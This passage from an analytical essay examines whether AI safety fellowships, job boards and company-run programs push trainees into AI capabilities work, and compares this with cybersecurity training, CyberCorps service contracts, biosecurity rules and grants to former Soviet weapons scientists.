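Programs can also train people for jobs that don't involve building models. In 2024, a commenter who worked in AI policy noticed that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI ranked highest when MATS asked fellows which employers interested them for a career fair. The commenter thought MATS's choice of mentors and fellows was partly responsible. ERA, by contrast, planned for two thirds of its fellows to work on governance.

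MATS replied that 44 percent of the cohort had worked on interpretability, and that some of the leading interpretability teams were at the companies. It had also struggled to find policy mentors. For its next programs, it had approached 25 policy researchers and asked them to tell others, and seven people had expressed interest. MATS now has separate tracks for policy and governance, for strategy and forecasting, and for founding and field-building.

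Kairos and Constellation created the Generator Residency to train the generalists they think the field lacks. It ran from June to August 2026, with room for 15 to 30 people. Residents were to spend a few weeks developing project ideas and meeting people in the field, and then run a project with a budget and a mentor.

Larkin lists two programs that have already come out of it. M3 is a paid fellowship for senior security professionals, and the Longitude DC Intensive helps technical people move into policy. Longitude could reduce spillover directly if it attracts engineers who would otherwise build more powerful models.

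The organisers hoped to place most job-seeking residents within 12 months, so the main results are due by August 2027. These tracks also take some promising researchers away from research. They can't remove spillover completely, because frontier companies also hire recruiters, program managers and lobbyists.

Technical programs sometimes unintentionally lead people into policy. At the end of ARENA's 2023 bootcamp, greater interest in governance was among the most common changes in participants' career plans. This surprised the organisers, who had aimed to produce technical researchers. They considered adding policy speakers or reading groups, which would be a cheap way to give engineers another option.

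### The 80,000 Hours job board

MATS recommends the 80,000 Hours job board to applicants, so the board's rules can influence people from many programs. In May 2023 a critic complained to 80,000 Hours about its listings for jobs at AI companies. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* describes some of these jobs as closer to lobbying or engineering support than to safety. The critic also objected that applicants received no warning about the companies' risky behavior.

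80,000 Hours was still defending such listings in February 2024. It believed that even a non-safety job at a frontier company could be the best step for some readers, and had earlier said that people could learn a lot there and gain a respected credential and useful contacts. This defense fits badly with the aim of limiting spillover, because someone who spends two years on a capabilities team to prepare for safety work does the harm before any safety work, and may never switch.

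Later that year, after safety researchers had left OpenAI and details of its restrictive exit agreements had become public, another critic asked 80,000 Hours to remove the company from the job board altogether. The critic accepted that some people might do good work there, but thought this took unusual skill and a clear plan for dealing with the company's culture, both of which some job board users may lack.

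The head of the job board agreed that OpenAI had behaved badly but kept listing some of its jobs. The board now listed only information security and direct safety work at OpenAI, a small fraction of the jobs the company advertised. Its listings for OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind linked to advice about working at an AI company. The head of the board judged jobs mainly by team. He was happy to see people join OpenAI's Alignment Science and Preparedness teams, but thought work on its Safety Systems team was more likely to blend into product development.

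The critic replied that OpenAI could call almost any job "alignment", and asked how 80,000 Hours would know if a description was misleading. The head of the job board said he would reconsider if a team's published research did not match its stated purpose. This check is reasonable, but it is slow and misses unpublished work. The board could also ask former members of a team what they worked on.

Another commenter argued that the listings could hardly help even if the jobs were good, because OpenAI is so well known that anyone likely to do valuable safety work there would find the vacancy anyway. A listing would therefore mostly affect undecided people, by making them think 80,000 Hours approved of the job. A warning might even strengthen that impression, because readers would assume that 80,000 Hours would list a job despite the risk only if it was very valuable.

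80,000 Hours denied that a listing was an endorsement and later reworded its disclaimers. One reader still could not find the disclaimer when skimming the page. Another suggested separate sections for jobs that 80,000 Hours recommends and jobs that might be worth considering. This would take very little effort and make the distinction much clearer than a footnote.

The argument about undecided readers is plausible, but some of them might become the most conscientious members of a safety team. 80,000 Hours could learn more by showing the company listings to a random half of consenting users, then asking all of them a year later where they had applied and what work they were doing. Until someone does this, listing only safety and security jobs seems a sensible compromise, because it avoids the clearest cases of spillover and leaves applicants free to find other jobs themselves.

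### Fellowships run by frontier companies

The Anthropic Fellows Program began as a pilot for 10 to 15 people, and more than 200 have taken part since early 2025. Anthropic's researchers propose projects that fit the company's priorities, and fellows choose from these and spend four months developing them.

Anthropic reports that more than 35 percent of fellows from past cohorts later joined the company to work full-time on AI safety. Longterm Wiki gives a somewhat higher figure of 40 percent, but Anthropic specifies that the jobs were in safety, at least by its own classification.

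The program has since expanded beyond safety. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists five tracks, including one on machine-learning systems and performance and one on reinforcement learning, both of which are skills a capabilities team needs. The 35 percent figure comes from earlier cohorts, so it may not help predict where fellows from these newer tracks will work. Applicants need good Python skills and an interest in Anthropic's mission but no machine-learning experience, so the program can bring newcomers into AI.

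Another fellowship recruits experts in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy and law. Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* job notice offers them $100,000 to $167,000 for four months to "evaluate, improve, and apply Claude's capabilities" in their fields. They will design tests and reinforcement-learning environments for difficult questions of judgment. Better judgment could make Claude more useful for safety research, but improving a model's capabilities is capabilities work under almost any definition, and few of these experts would otherwise have done it.

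High pay at Anthropic's programs has the opposite effect to a low MATS grant. It lets experienced people with families change careers, which a nonprofit stipend often does not, but it also makes it harder to tell who came for the mission. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* gives a rate for the Fellows Program that works out at about $200,000 a year, two and a half times the rate MATS will pay in January. The Anthropic Residency pays $350,000 to $500,000, which is also well above the MATS residency.

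The Residency's potential mentors include leaders of several alignment teams. Residents get time for private study, computing power and access to frontier models. Anthropic wants established scientists and engineers because it thinks AI research increasingly depends on framing a research agenda and judging what is worth doing. People who can do this are scarce in safety and hard for a capabilities team to replace.

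A physics professor who enters AI through the Residency might never have done so otherwise. If she stays in safety, the program has added one of the people the field needs most, but if she moves to pretraining, the spillover is much larger than from a typical MATS fellow. Anthropic could help outsiders judge the balance by reporting how many residents and fellows work on each team two years later, including those who changed teams after being hired.

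The table brings together the choices in the order in which an applicant would meet them.

| Choice | What it is meant to prevent | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising mainly to the AI safety community | Attracting people who just want an AI career | No comparison of later careers by channel |
| Required reading | Training people who do not understand the risks | Some people who knew the arguments founded frontier companies |
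| Low stipends | Applications made for money or status | Weak, since later pay can quickly make up for the loss |
| Assessing motivation | Admitting people who would readily switch to capabilities | 85% of one MATS cohort scored at least 6 out of 10; no link to later jobs |
| Choosing people already in machine learning | Adding newcomers to capabilities work | Plausible, but may also add fewer safety workers |
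| Research plans with threat models | Projects that only improve products | Median grade of 76 out of 100, which measures the plan and not its effect |
| Strategy discussion | Uncritical deference to mentors or employers | Little interest among MATS fellows |
| Teaching engineering through safety problems | Training that leads as easily to capabilities | Untested; the skills remain transferable |
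| Outside review before publication | Spreading dangerous methods | No results from these fellowships |
| Extensions and the MATS residency | Taking a company job for lack of money | One known case of a non-safety company job among 18 fellows; the residency is too new |
| Founder support | Dependence on frontier companies for jobs | Individual successes such as Apollo Research |
| Policy and generalist tracks | Giving more people the skills to build frontier models | Two new programs from the Generator Residency; job results due in 2027 |
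| Listing only safety and security jobs | Steering undecided people into capabilities | No data on how listings change applicants' decisions |
| Company-run fellowships | A shortage of researchers at the company, including in safety | Over 35% of past Anthropic fellows joined its safety work; no results for newer tracks |

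## What offensive cybersecurity and biosecurity training show

Teachers of cybersecurity and biology have taught potentially harmful skills for much longer than AI safety programs have. Governments also restrict how people use these skills through work contracts, export licences and background checks that go well beyond the safeguards of AI safety programs.

### Teaching defenders how to attack

Companies hire penetration testers to break into their computer systems and report the weaknesses before criminals find them. These testers need to know how break-ins work. Supporters of attack courses argue that other defenders do too, because someone who has never seen an intrusion from the attacker's side may fail to recognise one or guard the wrong part of a network.

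Critics reply that the same skills are more useful for attack than for defense. A defender has to close every serious hole in a network, while an attacker needs to find only one. A mediocre student might never become a good defender but still learn enough to cause damage.

This dispute became public in 2003, when the University of Calgary announced a course in which students would write computer viruses. Antivirus companies protested, and some said they would not hire its graduates. The university went ahead, but admitted only senior students and kept their work inside a closed laboratory.

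Supporters of such courses also point out that criminals can learn the same things online. If so, few of the attackers who take a course would have been harmless without it, and the share *q* in the formula for net effect is low. The argument is weaker for a student who had no interest in attacking anything before taking a course.

Many American universities now teach students how to attack computer systems. Oregon State University runs a security centre modelled on a teaching hospital, where students spend a year protecting schools, local governments and nonprofits under experienced staff. Their work includes penetration testing, according to the US National Science Foundation's *CyberCorps Scholarship for Service (SFS) 2025 Biennial Report* (2026). These students learn to attack under supervision and with a legitimate use for the skill, which seems safer than doing exercises on their own.

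Evidence on misuse by students consists mostly of individual cases. One of the three young men who built Mirai, a network of hijacked devices that disrupted much of the internet in 2016, was a computer science student at Rutgers University who had also attacked the university's network. His case does not show that a course made him more dangerous. To find out whether attack courses have that effect, a researcher would have to compare students who took them with similar students who did not. If one student in 1,000 commits a serious computer crime and a course doubles the rate, reliably detecting the difference would take more than 20,000 students in each group, and nobody seems to have done a study that large.

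Ethics teaching is just as hard to judge. In 2024, 81 new students on the scholarship program that NSF describes attended an online seminar series that covered research ethics, résumé writing and security clearances, but attendance figures don't show whether any of them later behaved better.

### A scholarship that requires government work

That program, the CyberCorps Scholarship for Service, controls its graduates' first jobs with a contract. The US government pays a cybersecurity student's tuition and living costs for up to three years. In return, the student must work in cybersecurity for a government body or another approved employer for at least as long as the scholarship lasted. The program aims to place at least 70 percent of its scholars in the federal executive branch.

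A graduate has 18 months to start a qualifying job, which the government's personnel office must approve. If she doesn't complete her service, she must repay the scholarship. Any amount she doesn't repay becomes a student loan, with interest from the date of the award.

By October 2025 the program had 5,341 graduates, and NSF reports that 95.3 percent had found a qualifying post. Among those who started their first job since 2015, more than four in five did so within six months of graduating. The National Security Agency (NSA) is the largest employer, having hired 846 graduates. It hacks foreign targets and protects American networks, so some graduates presumably carry out government-approved attacks as their job.

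The placement rate gives only a rough idea of how many graduates default. If it covers all 5,341 graduates, about 250 had no qualifying job. Some were still looking, some had permission not to serve and others owed the money back. Graduates who take a government job but leave too early also owe money, yet they still count as placed. NSF separately lists 21 students who were released from all or part of their obligation between 2018 and 2025 or, in three cases, had requests pending. These waivers are for reasons such as disability or extreme hardship, so they are not defaults.

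A 95 percent placement rate is far higher than any AI safety program reports, but much of it results from the contract, and people who sign such a contract probably wanted government work already. In NSF's evaluation, 72 percent of supervisors considered the program's graduates better than other employees in similar jobs. That result is better evidence about selection and training than about the contract. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the program consider measures besides placing every scholar.

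The government knows much less about what graduates do after their service. *Cybersecurity Workforce* (2022), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, found that graduates gave proof of employment only at the start and end of their service, although the law requires it every year. Surveys about how long they stayed in their first jobs had response rates of 32 to 50 percent, too low for reliable results. MATS, which has no legal power over its alumni, had a 46 percent response rate in 2024.

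The contract also depends on the government having jobs to offer. Defense One (2025) reported that from February 2025, agencies including NASA cancelled job offers to CyberCorps students during cuts to the federal workforce. Students who had done everything required of them faced large debts if they couldn't find another approved job in time. NSF stopped enrolling new students that autumn and resumed in January 2026.

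NSF has since extended the program to cover the use of AI in cybersecurity and the security of AI systems, and renamed it CyberAICorps. NSF has also paid for a course on AI alignment, so some future scholars may learn much the same material as AI safety fellows, but with a duty to use it in public service.

### Americans who hacked for the United Arab Emirates

People trained for government work can also take their skills elsewhere years later. Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke worked for US intelligence agencies or the military before becoming senior managers at a company in the United Arab Emirates that hacked for the Emirati government. According to Fox Business' *Ex-US intelligence operatives in UAE hacking case to cooperate with FBI*, they belonged to a secret unit called Project Raven, which helped the Emirates spy on its enemies.

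American law allows some such work, but anyone providing defense services to a foreign government must first get a licence from the State Department, as The Record's *US fines former NSA employees who provided hacker-for-hire services to UAE* explains. The U.S. Department of State (2023) later wrote that one of the three had helped develop hacking systems for the Emirates' intelligence gathering without the required licence, and that at least one of those systems fell under these export controls.

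In September 2021 the three made a deal with the Justice Department to avoid a trial. They agreed to pay $1,685,000 between them and accept restrictions on their future work, according to HSToday's *Three Former U.S. Intelligence Community and Military Personnel to Pay $1.68M Hacking*. The Justice Department called the agreement the first of its kind, SecurityWeek's *3 Former US Officials Charged in UAE Hacking Scheme* reports. The restrictions may well matter more to them than the money, which well-paid specialists could earn back if they were free to continue their careers.

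The case shows that licensing gives prosecutors rules they can enforce, though slowly. It also shows a limit of background checks. People in American intelligence jobs must pass strict checks for things like foreign ties and debts, but these do little to predict whether someone will accept a better offer from a friendly government ten years later.

Military training has also supplied staff to companies that sell spyware. Israel teaches many young conscripts to intercept and analyse communications, most famously in Unit 8200. The unit's veterans have founded or joined many companies that protect networks, but some work for companies that break into phones. The best known, NSO Group, sold its Pegasus spyware to governments, some of which used it against journalists and dissidents. The United States put NSO on a trade blacklist in November 2021.

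NSO had export licences from Israel's defense ministry. A licence therefore prevents harm only if the government granting it wants to prevent that harm. If a government saw faster AI progress as a national priority, it would have little reason to use licences to keep engineers away from capabilities teams.

### What biologists learn about misuse

Biologists faced the same question about research that could help both medicine and weapons. In 2004 a US National Research Council committee led by the geneticist Gerald Fink published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, usually called the Fink report. The committee named seven kinds of experiment that deserve review before they begin, such as those that would make a vaccine ineffective. It also recommended teaching scientists about misuse, and its proposals relied mainly on scientists to govern themselves.

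The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development of biological weapons but has no inspectors. Its member states have therefore taken an interest in what scientists know, and they discussed education and codes of conduct at their 2008 meetings.

Giulio Mancini and James Revill looked at life-science degrees in Europe in 2008 and found a dedicated biosecurity module at only 3 of 57 universities. In a 2009 survey of American life scientists by the National Research Council and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, about 15 percent of respondents said they had changed their work because of concern about misuse, for example by avoiding a project or holding back results. Only about a fifth of the 10,000 scientists approached had answered, and they were probably more concerned than the rest.

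The 15 percent figure is still useful because it counts actions, not just opinions. AI safety programs could likewise ask alumni whether they have ever dropped a project or kept a result private because it might speed up AI.

### The anthrax letters and background checks

In autumn 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax vaccine researcher at the US Army's main biodefense laboratory. He died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. A National Research Council panel found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from.

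If the FBI was right, someone the government had employed to prevent biological attacks carried out the worst one in recent American history. He would already have known the dangers of anthrax. Ethics courses may help scientists who have never considered misuse, but they can do little to stop someone who understands the harm and intends it.

Congress responded by requiring the FBI to check anyone who works with the most dangerous pathogens. It also greatly increased biodefense spending, which gave many more people access to those pathogens. Some people complain that warnings about AI similarly drew more people into building it, though biodefense researchers at least work under rules about who may handle which pathogens.

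A check for malicious people produces many false alarms because so few people are malicious. Suppose two of 10,000 researchers with access to dangerous pathogens are malicious. A check that flags 90 percent of malicious people and 5 percent of everyone else would flag about 500 researchers, at most two of them malicious.

Alumni who go into capabilities work are much more common. Suppose 10 of 100 fellows will do so, and an interview flags 60 percent of them and 10 percent of the others. It would flag 15 fellows, 6 of them correctly. That is a far higher share of correct flags than the pathogen check produces, even though the interview is less accurate.

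Screening could still be a mistake. If their places stayed empty, rejecting all 15 would keep 3 added workers out of capabilities (6 × 0.5) and lose about 2.4 added safety workers (8 × 0.3), using the worked example's shares of 50 and 30 percent. Rejecting them would do net good only if one capabilities hire did at least 0.8 times as much harm as one safety hire does good. MATS's break-even ratio implies a figure of 0.1 to 0.2, in which case the program should admit all 15.

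### Paying weapons scientists to do civilian work

When the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments feared that its weapons scientists would sell their knowledge abroad. State funding for Russian science fell by 75 percent between 1991 and 1994. The United States, Europe and Japan set up programs that paid the weapons scientists to do civilian research at home.

The fear had some basis. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* reports that the former director of one Soviet biological weapons institute, desperate for work, offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow in 1992. About 300 scientists from the Soviet biological weapons program emigrated to the United States, Europe and elsewhere, but nobody knew how many went to countries that might want such weapons. Nearly two decades later, a man who had worked for 30 years at a Soviet nuclear weapons institute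 was suspected of helping Iran's nuclear program. He denied it and said his earlier work had nothing to do with nuclear weapons, according to The Diplomat's *Spotting Nuclear Weapons Scientists* (2011).

Most scientists who left their laboratories seem to have moved into harmless work. Schweitzer (2000), in *Swords into Market Shares*, wrote that few had so far sold secrets, while tens of thousands had become traders and handymen. But the low number is not very reassuring, because one person can do so much damage. The National Academies warned that one or two people like Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, could be enough.

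Training could also spread the knowledge without any Russian scientist leaving the country, which Parrish and Robinson (2000) called "brain drain through training". In July 1998 the Russian government closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St. Petersburg on national security grounds. Such training is the closest of these precedents to capabilities spillover, because the teachers stayed in respectable jobs while their students took the skills elsewhere.

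The best evidence on whether grants helped comes from a survey by Deborah Yarsike Ball, an analyst at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and the sociologist Theodore Gerber. *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005) reported that a fifth of the scientists surveyed would consider working in a "rogue" state. Twelve percent of those with a Western grant would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea, compared with 25 percent of those without one, according to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a summary of a lecture by Ball.

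Ball concluded that "the programs work." If the grants caused the whole difference, 13 of every 100 scientists who received one were no longer willing to go. The largest program, the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), had spent $785.2 million on projects with 69,218 participants by the end of 2007, or about $11,300 each. At that price, changing one scientist's mind cost roughly $87,000, which is cheap if even a few of those scientists could have helped build a nuclear weapon.

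However, scientists who win grants may be more successful than those who don't, and so have less reason to leave. The conference paper on the survey, also called *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, found that Russian grants, which scientists also had to compete for, did not reduce willingness to go. If success alone explained the difference, the Russian grants should have shown the same pattern. But Russian grants were usually small, so perhaps only larger sums go to the scientists with the best prospects. Comparing successful applicants with rejected ones would have been more convincing, but Ball's figures combine rejected applicants with people who never applied.

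The choice of people to interview is a bigger problem. The 602 respondents in *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment* (Gerber and Ball, 2008) worked at 20 "open" institutes, which did both civilian and military research. The authorities would not give normal access to the closed institutes that specialised in weapons. The interviewers also had to replace 130 of the scientists they first chose, because they were working abroad or in other distant places. So the survey missed many of the people who had already left, much as a survey of AI safety alumni may miss those who have left the field.

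The answers are also hypothetical, since few respondents can ever have had an offer from North Korea. Most felt a strong moral responsibility for how others used their research, yet a fifth said they were willing to go there. An AI safety program that selects fellows for their stated concern about risk should expect some of them to feel the same conflict when a frontier company makes an offer.

Grants can also go to the wrong people. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) examined a similar program at the US Department of Energy, which reported helping more than 16,770 scientists. More than half of the about 6,450 scientists in a sample of projects claimed no weapons experience. Staff at 10 institutes said the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists, so the program was helping to sustain the old weapons institutes whose danger it was meant to reduce. The department also claimed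 it had created 2,790 long-term private jobs but had not checked the figure.

AI safety funders could make both mistakes. They might pay researchers who would never have joined a capabilities team, or support safety projects at a frontier company that mainly help it recruit. GAO found the first mistake by asking whether each scientist had weapons experience. A funder could similarly ask applicants for an extension grant whether they have applied to a capabilities team or have an offer from one, though applicants would soon learn that saying yes helps them get funded.

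### How the cases compare with AI safety

| Field | Is the harmful use illegal? | Does the harmful employer pay more? | Can governments license access? | Does anyone track where people go? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Usually, but a licence can make work for a foreign government legal | Often | Yes for services to foreign governments, hardly at all for knowledge | CyberCorps does during service, but poorly afterwards |
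| Biosecurity | Yes | There is no open job market | Yes, for the most dangerous pathogens | The US government knows who has approved access |
| Former Soviet weapons scientists | Mostly | Probably, in the 1990s | Partly, through secrecy rules and controls on travel | Very incompletely |
| AI safety training | No | Yes, often several times as much as a nonprofit | Not for individual researchers at present | Some programs do, through surveys and public profiles |

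A biology department would never present a job in a secret weapons program as a success, but AI safety programs send people into an industry where capabilities work is legal and admired, and where people in the field disagree about whether a given job does harm at all. Because the work is legal, prosecution and criminal background checks can't prevent any harm it does.

Licensing is also harder to apply to AI researchers. A biologist must first obtain a rare pathogen to misuse it, so governments can control most of the danger by controlling a small number of laboratories. Frontier AI research needs enormous computing power, which is also scarce, but the companies that own it are the employers critics worry about. Governments could license those companies, though licensing each engineer as well would add little, because a company with permission to build a model could easily get permission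 for its staff.

### Service contracts, grants and tracking for AI safety

An AI safety program could copy CyberCorps by turning a fellow's stipend into a loan if she joined a capabilities team. This would probably fail because the stipend is small compared with a capabilities salary. By GAO's figures, CyberCorps had awarded about $132,000 per recipient by 2022. Its recent graduates earn $84,587 a year on average, so a graduate who defaults owes about 19 months' pay. A MATS fellow with a $350,000 job could repay her $19,200 stipend with three weeks' pay. To deter her as strongly, MATS would have to set the debt at about $550,000, which hardly anyone would agree to.

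Somebody would also have to decide which jobs count. CyberCorps has a personnel office that approves each job, and its basic rule is fairly easy to apply because it depends on whether the employer is part of the government. An AI safety program would have to decide whether safety teams at frontier companies count, which experts disagree about. The program would also punish people who looked for a safety job and could not find one, as CyberCorps nearly did in 2025. AI safety has so many more applicants than jobs that this could happen every year.

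Redirection grants seem more promising, at least for alumni who are short of money. The Russian survey is some evidence that extension funding like MATS's keeps such people in safety work. It is much weaker evidence about alumni who already have an income and are choosing between $100,000 at a nonprofit and $350,000 at a frontier company, because harmful work attracts them with high pay, interesting problems and the best computers, whereas poverty pushed the Russian scientists towards it.

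AI safety programs could also adopt closer supervision during training. Oregon State's students use their new skills to protect schools and charities. AI safety fellows could similarly spend part of a bootcamp testing models for an outside evaluator or a government institute, which would introduce them to at least one employer outside the frontier companies.

Tracking alumni should be much easier in AI safety than in the older fields. Intelligence staff often cannot say where they work, and a scientist helping a hostile state has reason to hide it, but most AI researchers list their employer on a public profile. If checking each profile took 10 minutes, one person could look up all 527 MATS alumni in about 88 hours. The checks would need to continue for years. The three men in the Project Raven case had careers in government before they went to the Emirates, so a program that recorded only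 the first job after training would have counted them all as successes.
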